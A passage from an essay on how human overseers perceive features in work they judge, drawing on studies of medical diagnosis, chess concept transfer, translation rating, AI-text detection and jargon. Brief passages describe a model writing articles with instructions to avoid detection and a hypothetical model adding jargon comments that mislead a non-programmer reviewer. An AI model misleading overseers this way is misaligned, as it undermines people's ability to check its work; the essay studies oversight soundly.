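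The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff argues that what a novice gains from being shown a feature depends on the kind of feature. In an example from *Forming Impressions* (2020), a birdwatcher shows a novice an American robin and points out its black head and the white ring around its eye. The novice infers from these markings that the bird must be a robin, but it doesn't *look* like a robin to them as it does to the birdwatcher. In another example, a physicist explains why two problems about pulleys need different principles, and the problems may then seem different to the novice, as they do to the physicist.

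Chudnoff's explanation is that perception depends on specialized processes that change only with long training, whereas a problem can seem different as soon as someone guides us through a better way of thinking about it. The examples are illustrations rather than experiments, and Chudnoff notes that the explanation fails if intuitions have to be fast and automatic. But the contrast suggests that it may be easier to get a novice to see a race condition than to see a bird as an expert does, because a programmer can explain the collision step by step. We can't tell from either example how the novice would do with the next bird or problem.

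The people who read the chick-sexing sheet were probably more like the novice birdwatcher. They saw a round bump, remembered the rule and concluded that the chick was male. This was enough for a test in which the sheet told them to study the pictures carefully, but might not be for sexing a thousand chicks an hour.

### Whether training lasts and transfers

Medical schools have tried to teach students to find features by giving them a lot of practice with images. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 students diagnosed pictures of skin diseases before, during and at the end of a dermatology course, with different pictures each time. The students became more accurate, faster and more confident, and their lists of the features they based their decisions on also improved. But they were also taking the course, so it is hard to say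 how much of the improvement came from the practice.

Gains of this kind can fade quickly. *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills* reports that the average score of 203 medical students rose from 52.7 to 68.4 after an online tutorial on reading electrocardiograms (ECGs). Scores then fell from 67.4 to 60.2 among students retested after two to four weeks, and from 71.4 to 60.8 among those retested after 10 to 12 weeks. So students lost roughly half the gain within a month but seem to have kept the rest for longer. They learned from a tutorial, and gains from repeated practice with images might last better or worse.

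More practice may not help much either. In *Does self-modulated learning vs. algorithm-regulated learning of dermatology morphology affect learning efficiency*, some students chose how long to practice naming the shapes of skin lesions, while a computer program set this for others. The second group spent twice as long and completed 80% more cases, but scored about the same on a test soon afterwards. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

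For an overseer, it matters more whether training transfers to cases that differ from the practice material, because an AI system's next mistake may not resemble the last one. *A pragmatic randomised controlled trial of SAFMEDS to produce fluency*, which studied rapid practice with ECGs, warns that such practice may encourage students to recognize surface patterns without understanding the heart problems behind them. It recommends practice with varied, unfamiliar and increasingly complex cases.

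Some medical schools have tried to train students' general observation skills by having them describe paintings. Matsumoto (2026), in *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, reviewed 18 studies of such courses. The best-supported result was that students listed more elements or signs in images afterwards. The studies did not show that students made better diagnoses, or that skill in observing art carried over to medical work. Many of the studies also had weak designs or misused statistics, so they could have missed a real benefit.

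### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

In these studies, somebody could already name the features. It is harder to teach the features used by an AI system that is better than any human expert and can't explain what it relies on. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four leading chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

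They looked for concepts in the program's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its neural network computes for each position. For each candidate concept, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then searched for a list of weights *v* that was as simple as possible and satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ are the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations along a worse one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight in *v* and adding the results. A list *v* that meets this condition measures something that AlphaZero's preferred continuation has at least as much of as the worse one.

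Many such lists would be useless to a person. According to the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers therefore kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from games between humans. They taught each concept through example positions because a verbal label would have oversimplified it. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

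The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's continuation in a higher percentage of the new puzzles than of the first ones.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The final puzzles were new, so the results are evidence that the players found something unaided, which the patient photographs did not show. But each grandmaster worked on only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, so each percentage is based on roughly 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth player's improvement was about one more puzzle solved. The teaching failed completely for one of the concepts. The researchers taught all four players, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just by getting used to the puzzles.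 A grandmaster might also learn that AlphaZero tends to play surprising quiet moves, and start looking for those, without grasping the particular concept.

Schut and colleagues also chose world-class players as students, including former and current world champions, because they expected such players to be able to pick up patterns from a few examples. A casual player would probably have learned much less from the same positions. Concepts will also not be easy to extract from every system. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess program of grandmaster strength. They could detect familiar human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but only 50–65% in the later stages. A teacher looking for human concepts in those later stages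 would therefore have less to show students.

### When the pointer is wrong

All these teachers pointed to features that were really there. An overseer can't count on this, especially if an AI system is pointing out features to criticize or defend another system's work.

LeBlanc tested what happens when a suggested diagnosis is wrong. Twenty medical students looked at eight photographs of patients, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were correct, and the others were plausible but wrong, with case histories that fit them. The students listed all the important signs in each photograph and rated how likely the diagnosis was. Two experienced internists had agreed beforehand on which signs of the correct disease were visible and which signs of the wrong disease a person might mistakenly report. LeBlanc repeated the experiment with 20 residents, who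 were qualified doctors training in family medicine. In a later experiment, other students received one suggestion, studied the photograph, and then received the rival suggestion before listing the signs.

| Who, and what LeBlanc suggested | Signs of the correct disease reported | Signs of the wrong disease reported |
|---|---|---|
| Students, correct disease | 49% | 5.7% |
| Students, wrong disease | 35% | 26.5% |
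| Residents, correct disease | 52.7% | 8.4% |
| Residents, wrong disease | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Students, correct disease, then wrong | 43.7% | 14% |
| Students, wrong disease, then correct | 40.6% | 21.4% |

A wrong suggestion made people miss real signs and report signs that weren't there. Some students mistook a man's tan for jaundice, although the whites of his eyes weren't yellow. Others reported the "moon-shaped face" of Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder, in a boy whose glands were swollen from mumps. The residents' extra experience didn't clearly protect them from these errors.

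Four of the real signs could easily be mistaken for signs of the wrong disease. When LeBlanc suggested the correct disease, students identified these signs correctly in 82.5% of cases, misread them in 2.5% and left them out in 15%. When LeBlanc suggested the wrong disease, they identified them correctly in only 40% of cases, misread them in 32.5% and left them out in 27.5%. So whether similar people see, misread or miss the same sign can depend on what someone has just told them.

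Even with the wrong disease in mind, people reported a larger share of the real signs than of the false ones. But doubting a suggestion did not reliably protect them from it. In another experiment, LeBlanc sometimes paired the wrong disease with a case history that pointed to the correct one. Students then accepted the wrong disease less often, but still reported 25.2% of its signs, compared with 27.5% when the history supported it. The conflicting history made a bigger difference to residents, who reported 22% of the signs instead of 35%.

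Students who heard the correct diagnosis second reported nearly as many of its signs as those who heard it first, so a late suggestion can still reveal a missed feature. But they also kept reporting many of the false signs. LeBlanc concludes that students could not "unsee" a sign once they had seen and labeled it.

This conclusion may be a little too strong. When the correct diagnosis followed the wrong one, the share of false signs fell from 26.5% to 21.4%, and misreadings of the four ambiguous signs fell from 32.5% to 22.5%. With ten students per condition, the drop for the ambiguous signs is from 13 misreadings to 9, which could be chance or a modest real correction. It is safer to conclude that a second opinion adds observations more readily than it removes mistaken ones. LeBlanc suggests making trainees argue for the other diagnosis instead of just hearing about it, but did not test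 this.

Ambiguous photographs can't be the whole explanation. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks taught people to recognize four imaginary species from clear line drawings. Each species had a typical torso, tail and number of legs, and anyone who counted these features could classify every new animal correctly. Before each answer, the experimenter asked how likely the animal was to belong to a particular species.

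Some participants said they had relied on a list of typical features, without a rule for counting them. They were shown animals that shared one feature with a wrong species, drawn exactly as it had looked in that species during training. On average, these participants chose the wrong species in 4.09 of 12 cases when the question named it, compared with 2.48 when the question named the right one. The suggestion had less effect when the researchers tilted the drawing of the shared feature slightly, although its description, such as "two legs", stayed the same.

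Hannah and Brooks infer that these people responded more to the familiar look of particular legs than to the words "two legs". If so, a learner can use the name of a feature to choose which examples to study, but still needs the examples. A non-programmer who has learned the term "race condition" and seen one example may approve a patch with a race condition that looks different, or object to a harmless patch that looks like the example.

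### Complete lists and diagnostic software

Pointing out every feature and leaving the overseer to judge, as a way to avoid misleading suggestions, might hinder some overseers. In the skin-disease experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, a full list of features helped trainees but hindered experienced doctors. *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, 2004) supplied complete and accurate lists, whereas doctors usually report fewer features than they later agree are present.

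The lists were accurate, so the harm must have come from what they included or how people used them. A complete list gives an irrelevant freckle the same prominence as the rash that settles the diagnosis. An experienced doctor who would normally ignore the freckle now has to explain it or decide to dismiss it. Novices can have the same problem when they make the list themselves. LeBlanc describes an experiment in which undergraduates learned to read ECGs. Those who had to list all the features before considering a diagnosis included more irrelevant ones and diagnosed less accurately than those who began with a possible diagnosis.

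Instructions for overseers are hard to design because people who look without a hypothesis miss relevant features and pick up irrelevant ones, while people with a wrong hypothesis misread what they see. LeBlanc's last experiment tested whether narrowing the choice of diagnoses would reduce this misreading. Forty-six undergraduates learned the features of ten ECG diagnoses and then read new ECGs, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of them knew that only three diagnoses were possible, which should have made it easier to consider the alternatives, but the suggestion affected them as much as it affected the others.

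After a single training session, the undergraduates could find in new cases many of the features that experts look for, but the suggested diagnosis still influenced what they reported. They found 84% of the features that pointed to the correct diagnosis when it was suggested, and 69% when a wrong one was suggested. A wrong suggestion also made them more likely to report features of that diagnosis that were absent, raising the share reported from 13% to 29%.

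LeBlanc uses these results to criticize diagnostic software. Programs such as Quick Medical Reference take a patient's signs and return possible diseases in order of likelihood. They are meant to correct doctors who forget how rare a disease is or who change their minds too little in response to new evidence. LeBlanc cites a study in which consulting such programs increased the share of cases where users came up with the correct diagnosis by 6%, and by 9% for students. But the programs depend on the doctor being able to collect the signs before considering any diagnosis. If a doctor already suspects Cushing's disease and enters "moon-shaped face" for a boy with mumps, the program will give that sign the correct weight even though the boy doesn't have it.

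An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a certain sign appears in 80% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. If doctors report the sign accurately, a patient with a reported sign has an 80/(80 + 10), or 89%, chance of having the disease. Now suppose that doctors who suspect the disease also report the sign in 30% of the patients who don't have the sign. They will report it in 86% of patients with the disease and 37% of those without the disease, so a patient with a reported sign now has only an 86/(86 + 37), or 70%, chance of having the disease. A program that uses the textbook figures of 80% and 10% will still give 89%, because it treats the doctor's suspicion as independent evidence.

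The same problem affects any formula that combines features coded by people, but some formulas can limit the damage. Einhorn fitted his weights to how long the patients had lived, so a feature that the pathologists coded unreliably would tend to get a smaller weight. A program with fixed textbook weights doesn't make this adjustment, and neither formula can account for a sign that the doctor never recorded.

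## Is a new feature only a new weighting of old ones?

Experts and novices receive much the same light when they look at a day-old chick, and the same characters when they open the balance patch, so whatever an expert perceives must come from input the novice also has. Perhaps the expert programmer encodes nothing new and has only learned to combine the same characters differently. If every "new" feature is some weighting of shared inputs, there is no real difference between saying that experts encode different features and saying that they weight shared features differently.

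### The Martian cells

Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, argue that people sometimes create features when they learn to sort things into categories. They reject the common assumption that people have a fixed set of features and learn a new category only by selecting, weighting and combining them.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Schyns and Rodet with drawings of "Martian cells", each made of several blobs. Every cell in category X contained a blob x, every cell in category Y contained a blob y, and every cell in category XY contained x and y joined together. One group learned X and Y before XY, and another learned XY first. By the end, both groups could reliably classify all three kinds, so everyone could see both blobs.

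The researchers also showed them cells that contained x and y in separate places. People who had started by learning X and Y put these cells in XY, while people who had started by learning XY put them in X or Y. Schyns and colleagues conclude that the first group saw the joined blobs as two features and the second group saw them as one.

The journal printed the article with commentaries, and several commentators thought a fixed set of features could explain this result. Wiemer-Hastings and Graesser suggested that the two groups weighted the same features differently. For example, people who learned XY first may have given more weight to whether the blobs touched. Tijsseling argued that people build all their features from a minimal set that the visual system supplies, such as lines, angles and colors. The letter A looks like a three-line scribble at first and later becomes a unit that readers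 find quickly. On this account, the unit saves time but doesn't let the reader represent anything new.

Schyns and colleagues reply that a physical system can gain abilities that it couldn't get by recombining what it started with. They describe a 1950s device in which an electric current grew metal threads between electrodes in a solution of metal salts. The device had no sound detector at the start, but its threads could grow until it distinguished a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100. This is a good answer to the claim that feature creation is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone created a feature while looking at Martian cells.

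The experiment probably can't settle the question. Schyns and colleagues concede that lacking a feature has the same effect on behavior as giving it zero weight. They also point out that a weighting account can fit almost any result if the researcher can choose the features afterwards. For example, a researcher could easily add "whether the blobs touched" to the list after seeing the results.

### What attention-weighting models leave fixed

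Most formal models of categorization start from a list of features that the researcher supplies. In an attention-weighting model, each object has a value on several dimensions, such as size and brightness. In a simple version, the distance between two objects is a weighted sum of their differences:

distance = w₁ × (difference in size) + w₂ × (difference in brightness)

The model compares a new object with remembered members of each category and favors the category whose members are closest. If only size predicts the category, learning raises w₁ and lowers w₂, so differences in size have more effect. Similarly, Goldstone found that after people practiced sorting squares by size or by brightness, they were better at telling whether two squares differed on that dimension, especially near the category boundary.

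Learning changes the weights in such a model but not the dimensions. Two objects that match on every dimension have a distance of zero whatever the weights are. Patches A and B are two such objects for an overseer who registers only readability and tests.

Palmeri, who defends these models in a commentary on Schyns and colleagues, accepts that the models don't explain where their dimensions come from. For complex objects, researchers often derive the dimensions statistically from people's similarity judgments, and the models then predict categorization very well. But dimensions derived this way can reflect only differences that those people noticed.

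Palmeri also argues that a simple attention mechanism working on a huge set of features may be more plausible than an unspecified mechanism for creating new ones. Models that store every example a person has seen are now among the most successful in psychology, though psychologists once dismissed them for seeming to need too much memory. The argument is reasonable as a claim about the brain, but even if a non-programmer's brain already contains all the raw material for detecting race conditions, no one could tell that from their approval of a patch.

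French and Weaver, two other commentators, think that adults seldom need new features for everyday objects, just as English speakers already have all the sounds they need to learn another English word. They expect people to create far more features in abstract fields such as chess and mathematics, and they say the process is often slow and difficult. They had no data on this, but if they are right, judging code or research is more likely to require new features than sorting ordinary objects.

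### Which combinations count as old

Whether a feature is new also depends on how freely we may combine the old ones. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, distinguish three things Schyns and colleagues might mean by calling a feature "not derivable" from existing ones.

- Nobody could compute it from the existing features at all. Hummel and Kellman call this absurd, because the visual system must compute everything it detects from what the early stages of vision provide.
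- It is not a weighted sum of existing features, although a more complicated formula could produce it. Ordinary neural networks learn features of this kind.
- It is an abstract property, such as being square, that no list of patterns on the retina can define. A new pattern might also be a square, and much of any given pattern has nothing to do with squareness. Hummel and Kellman say that nobody has shown how people could learn such properties.

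Whether two processes use the same lock is a feature that can't be written as a weighted sum of which lock each one uses. Suppose each process uses either lock 1 or lock 2, and a patch is safe exactly when both use the same one. Let a patch gain *a* points if the first process uses lock 2 and *b* points if the second does. The two safe patches score 0 and *a* + *b*, and the two unsafe ones score *a* and *b*. Each pair has the same total, so no choice of *a* and *b* can put both safe patches above both unsafe ones. But if we add "both use the same lock" as a feature, a positive weight on it alone is enough.

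So "same lock" is a new feature if we allow only weighted sums, but not if we allow any formula. Latimer makes a similar point about symmetry in another commentary. Anyone can tell from a list of a shape's parts whether the shape is symmetrical, but only if the list includes the parts' positions. Schyns and colleagues themselves write that novelty "implies a reference point".

Dawson (2002) argues in *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip* that the conflict between a fixed mental architecture and learned features disappears if we distinguish the properties of objects from those of the system that detects them. For example, a race condition is in a patch before anyone reads it. A programmer who learns to detect it gains an ability without necessarily gaining any new basic mental machinery.

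### Does practice change the senses or the decision?

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute about *perceptual learning*, the improvement that comes from practicing a perceptual task. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Series (2011) describe two kinds of model. In models of *representation modification*, practice changes the sensory neurons themselves, for example by making each one respond to a narrower range of angles. In models of *reweighting*, the neurons respond as before, but practice changes how much each one contributes to the decision.

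People who practice judging lines at one angle often improve little on lines at right angles to it. Many researchers inferred that practice changes the neurons at early stages of vision, which are tuned to particular angles. But Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning*, point out that reweighting would produce the same result. Lines at right angles activate largely different neurons, so giving more weight to one group does little to improve judgments that depend on the other.

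Petrov and colleagues had people judge the orientation of targets against visual noise for eight days. The targets and the task stayed the same, but the noise alternated between two kinds. People improved with practice but got worse each time the noise changed, and this drop didn't shrink over five changes and 9,600 trials. If people had learned separate weights for each kind of noise, the drop should have faded. Petrov and colleagues infer that people used one set of weights for both kinds and had to readjust it each time.

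They then built a model whose sensory units never change. Learning strengthens the connection between a unit and the decision if the unit's activity helps predict the correct answer. Given images as input, the model reproduced both the improvement and the drops. Reweighting alone can therefore explain these results, although this doesn't prove that people's sensory neurons stayed the same.

Recordings from trained monkeys give mixed evidence that training changes neurons. Schoups and colleagues found that neurons tuned to angles about 20 degrees from the trained one became more sensitive to small changes in angle. Ghose and colleagues didn't find this. Only one of their 64 statistical tests for effects of training was significant, fewer than the three or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. Yang and Maunsell found modestly sharper tuning in neurons at an intermediate stage of vision.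 Petrov and colleagues consider the reported changes too small to explain how much the monkeys improved.

Brain imaging in people gives more support to early changes. *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?*, a blog post based on its author's book about perceptual learning, describes an experiment in which Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel trained people to detect a faint pattern at a 45-degree angle. After training, the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes, responded more strongly to that pattern but not to others. This could mean that the neurons changed, or that people had learned to direct their attention differently. Dosher (2020), a leading proponent of reweighting, accepts that both early changes and reweighting may occur.

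### What the expert experiences

Philosophers ask whether experts and novices have different visual experiences when they look at the same thing. Landers's *Specialized Visual Experiences* compares four answers, which we can illustrate with a tree expert and a novice both looking at the same pine.

- Susanna Siegel argues that the expert's experience represents the tree *as a pine*, which the novice's does not.
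- Connolly argues that the expert attends to different simple properties, such as the particular shape and color of the leaves.
- Landers argues that the expert sees an overall pattern, or *gestalt*, which is an abstract arrangement of simple properties that pines generally share.
- Others could hold that both people have the same experience and that the expert just makes a better judgment about it.

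Landers supports the third answer with an experiment by Gauthier and Tarr, who trained people to recognize imaginary creatures called Greebles over an average of 3,240 trials. The trained people recognized a part of a Greeble better when the other parts were in their usual places than when the top parts had been rotated by 15 degrees. Novices showed no such difference. Similarly, dog experts were worse at recognizing photographs of dogs when the photographs were upside down, while novices did equally well either way. Landers accepts that such results don't directly rule out the other answers.

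For oversight, it mostly doesn't matter who is right. A programmer who sees a race condition at a glance and one who works it out line by line will both reject the patch. But the answer could affect how experts fail and how novices should learn. Experts who rely on an overall pattern might miss a flaw when the code has an unfamiliar layout, as the dog experts struggled with upside-down dogs. If experts mainly attend to different simple properties than novices do, a short instruction about where to look may help novices a lot, as it did with the chicks. Learning to see a new overall pattern probably takes much more practice.

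### New to whom?

The dispute is easier to settle if we ask what a developer can collect from the overseer. Suppose a non-programmer learns to notice race conditions, and the only change in their brain is the strength of some connections. Before training, they gave patches A and B the same score, so no correction of their ratings could separate them. Afterwards, they score B lower. A neuroscientist could call this reweighting, but it is a new feature for anyone who has only the ratings.

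The objection about shared inputs is therefore correct, but it doesn't help the developer much. The text of the patch contains everything needed to find the race condition, so another person or a program could find it there. But they would have to examine the patch anew, because the overseer's ratings don't contain its text.

Collecting more information from the overseer can turn a new feature into a combination of old ones. If an overseer reports which lock each process uses, a developer can work out whether the locks match, even if the overseer doesn't know that matching matters. Similarly, when physics students circled the same words as the experts, those words might let someone else work out which principle applies, though the students' overall difficulty ratings probably would not.

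The developer also has to know what the overseer's words mean. In a commentary on Schyns and colleagues, Brooks notes that dermatologists use the word "vesicles" for small blisters in both contact dermatitis and herpes, but expect them to look different in the two diseases. A student who knows only the general meaning may tick the same box on a form as a dermatologist without having encoded the same feature. In a similar example from Tanaka, a novice birdwatcher might call a woodpecker's beak "pointed" and an expert might call it "elongated and pointed". If a form asks only whether the beak is pointed, both will give the same answer.

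Knowing what a developer can collect still doesn't explain why a feature is missing from the ratings. An overseer who notices race conditions but doesn't care about them gives the same ratings as one who never notices them. The developer could ask the first overseer to report race conditions separately and use those reports right away, but the second would have to learn what a race condition is before reporting any.

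## How lay and expert judges differ on text, translation, code and research

Some studies that compare lay and expert judges of translations, articles and research proposals ask them to mark each error or explain each verdict, as well as give ratings. Machine translation researchers have long made such comparisons.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that a machine could translate Chinese news into English as well as people did. They relied on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) objects that they gave no details of these workers' linguistic expertise, and that people without training in translation might not notice subtle differences. It cites a project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did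 and changed very little when they edited them. The edits are better evidence than the scores that the workers missed errors, because people whose job is to fix errors will often fix even small ones they don't mind. Workers who left errors alone probably hadn't noticed them, unless they were in a hurry.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues compared the two groups on a larger scale. They used news texts from WMT, an annual evaluation campaign for translation systems, with ten translations of each text. People had written three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked the errors in each short passage and labeled them by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error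 and 1 point for most minor errors. The table shows how five of the ten German translations ranked.

| Version | WMT's original ratings | Crowd workers | Professionals, same scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

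The crowd's average scores for the ten versions all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Raters who don't notice mistranslations would give good and bad translations similar scores, but so would raters who notice them and think they hardly matter.

The paraphrase helps separate these explanations. Linguists made it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, and it had fewer major and minor errors than any of the seven machine translations. Anyone who noticed the same errors as the professionals would therefore have to rank it above all seven, however they weighed major errors against minor ones. But WMT's original raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. They must have missed errors in the machine translations, seen errors in the paraphrase that weren't there, or judged on something else. Unusual weights could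 explain the ranking only if the raters cared a great deal about some rare type of error, such as added words with no basis in the source, which were more common in the other two human translations than in the machine translations.

Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. If so, literalness is a proxy feature. A rater can match a literal translation to the source almost word by word, and a close match is some evidence that nothing was left out. But a skilled translator may restructure the whole sentence, and a rater who relies on matching will mistake a correct translation for a wrong one. The raters gave scores without reasons, so we can't check this explanation.

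For Chinese–English, WMT's crowd workers could not perceive some features, whatever their skill, because they were not shown the Chinese text. They compared each translation with a human reference translation, so a correct translation could look wrong just because it differed from the reference. In WMT's ratings, the only human translation included came last of nine, while both groups of professionals ranked it second of ten.

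Marking errors also separates what raters observe from how much each error counts, so the weights can be changed without anyone rereading the translations. Freitag and colleagues tried counting a major error as anything from one to ten minor errors, and settled on five because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. Counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, ranked the systems in almost the same order as the full score.

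### Which errors each group marks

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the errors marked by highly skilled professional translators with those marked by the assessors who had worked for WMT, which is more direct than comparing scores. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the assessors had marked, but the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. These figures imply that the professionals marked about four times as many errors (0.90 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.3).

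If lay judges fail to see some features, we would expect this pattern, in which their list is short and the experts' list contains nearly all of it. The physics students, by contrast, circled nearly all the words that experts did. But those words were on the page, while a reader has to compare two texts to find a translation error.

The assessors may have seen some of the remaining 79%, though, and given them little weight. A person can notice an awkward phrase and decide that it isn't bad enough to mark. Another group of annotators, who used WMT's simple marking method, marked 52% of the professionals' errors. So some of the assessors' misses may come from how they worked or how much time they took, not from what they could see. The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that this other group marked. The remaining 35% could be false alarms or real errors that the professionals overlooked,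 and the overlap alone can't show which.

### Recognizing machine-written articles

Anyone who reads English can follow a magazine article, so basic comprehension shouldn't affect how well readers can tell that a machine wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave readers a mix of articles from American newspapers and magazines and machine-written articles with the same titles and subtitles. The readers labeled each article as human or machine-written, rated their confidence, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

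| First 60 articles | Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing | Five people who often did |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles they identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles they wrongly labeled as machine-written | 52% | 4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers' accuracy was close to chance, but they were almost as confident as the others. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles across five experiments. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. The researchers had first found one reader who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with a similar background, and all four did well. That makes it less likely that the five happened to be talented.

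One error in the explanations was that inexperienced readers expected people to write more grammatically than machines, while frequent users knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. Both groups could see the grammar, but the inexperienced readers drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing how their judgments of grammar are counted would correct this, and so would telling them in one sentence that people make more mistakes.

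Errors in judging vocabulary are harder to correct. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of a machine, while frequent users looked for words that AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Fanciness is a poor proxy for this overuse, because "crucial" isn't a fancy word and a reader who notices only fanciness can't pick it out. Inexperienced readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, which led them to mislabel many human articles. They may have given tone too much weight or missed differences between kinds of neutral prose. It's unclear from their explanations which, and people can also give reasons that had little to do with their decision.

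The researchers then compiled the experts' explanations into a guide and gave it to AI models to test whether it could replace the experts. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering, it identified 42% of the machine-written articles without the guide and 78% with it, while its false alarms rose from 2% to 11%. But the guide hardly helped with articles by a stronger model, o1-pro, that had instructions for avoiding detection. GPT-4o caught one of these 30 articles, while the experts' majority vote caught all 30. Perhaps the experts used clues they hadn't put into words, or GPT-4o couldn't recognize the guide's clues when they were subtle.

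Some of the experts relied on proxies too. One depended heavily on AI vocabulary and had never used Claude. This reader identified 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude round as AI-written. Another too readily took informality as a sign of human writing, and identified only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of those it wrote with instructions to avoid detection. An overseer who judges one AI system's output expertly may therefore judge the next system's much less well. These failures did not show in the majority vote because the other readers used other clues.

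### Jargon and fluent prose

Overseers often judge explanations of things they don't understand. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied how laypeople do this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first, people read circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One explanation of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Other versions added jargon about charged leptons and electromagnetic waves, or replaced the ordinary words with it.

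Circular explanations without jargon got an average satisfaction rating of 2.81. Adding jargon raised this by 0.68 points, and replacing ordinary words with jargon raised it by 0.40, although replacement also made the explanations harder to understand. Explanations that described every step from cause to effect averaged 4.40 without jargon. Their rating stayed about the same when the researchers added jargon and fell by 0.39 when jargon replaced ordinary words. Adding jargon to circular explanations therefore closed roughly 40% of the gap in satisfaction between them and complete explanations without jargon.

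People noticed the gaps in circular explanations when there was no jargon. With jargon, they rated the same explanations as having fewer gaps, which suggests that they assumed the unfamiliar words filled them. They were therefore paying attention to whether an explanation had gaps, but misjudged it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, so people hadn't learned anything from the jargon. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, so apparent expertise can't explain why only circular ones benefited.

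Jargon can be a proxy feature for a real mechanism, because people who know the mechanism tend to use technical terms, but training can break this link too. If a model adds a comment about "transactional consistency" to the balance patch, a non-programmer who was about to ask what happens when two deposits arrive together might take the comment as the answer.

A developer can't undo this effect by subtracting points for jargon. Subtracting 0.68 points would correct the ratings of the circular explanations, but it would also penalize complete explanations, which had gained nothing from their jargon. The right correction depends on whether the explanation is circular, which the ratings don't show.

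Asking people to re-examine an explanation works better. When Cruz and Lombrozo had people try to write their own explanations and then rate the originals again, satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for circular explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without. A follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer also reduced the effect of jargon. Like the security hint that helped code reviewers, both methods get people to check something they could already check. They would help less with flaws that are harder to notice than a missing step. None of these experiments compared lay readers with experts, who might also accept familiar terms in place of an argument.

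Good writing can have a similar effect. The position paper *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters confuse fluency with truthfulness, because people more readily believe a statement that is easy to process. It attributes this to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. If this is right, asking overseers to rate accuracy and style separately won't make the two ratings fully independent, because a pleasant style will raise both. This would weaken the approach that worked for Einhorn, who combined pathologists' separate codes in a formula.

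The problem may affect how researchers judge medical answers. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used agree–disagree scales to measure the factual correctness or completeness of AI output. They warn that such ratings could lead researchers to conclude that a model's answers are as thorough as a doctor's when they are only as readable. They recommend breaking an answer into single factual claims and checking each one. This removes much of the influence of style, but a rater still has to know whether each claim is true. It also doesn't detect claims that the answer should have made but left out.

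### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no answer key, and the only way to find out whether it works is to do the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the study. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

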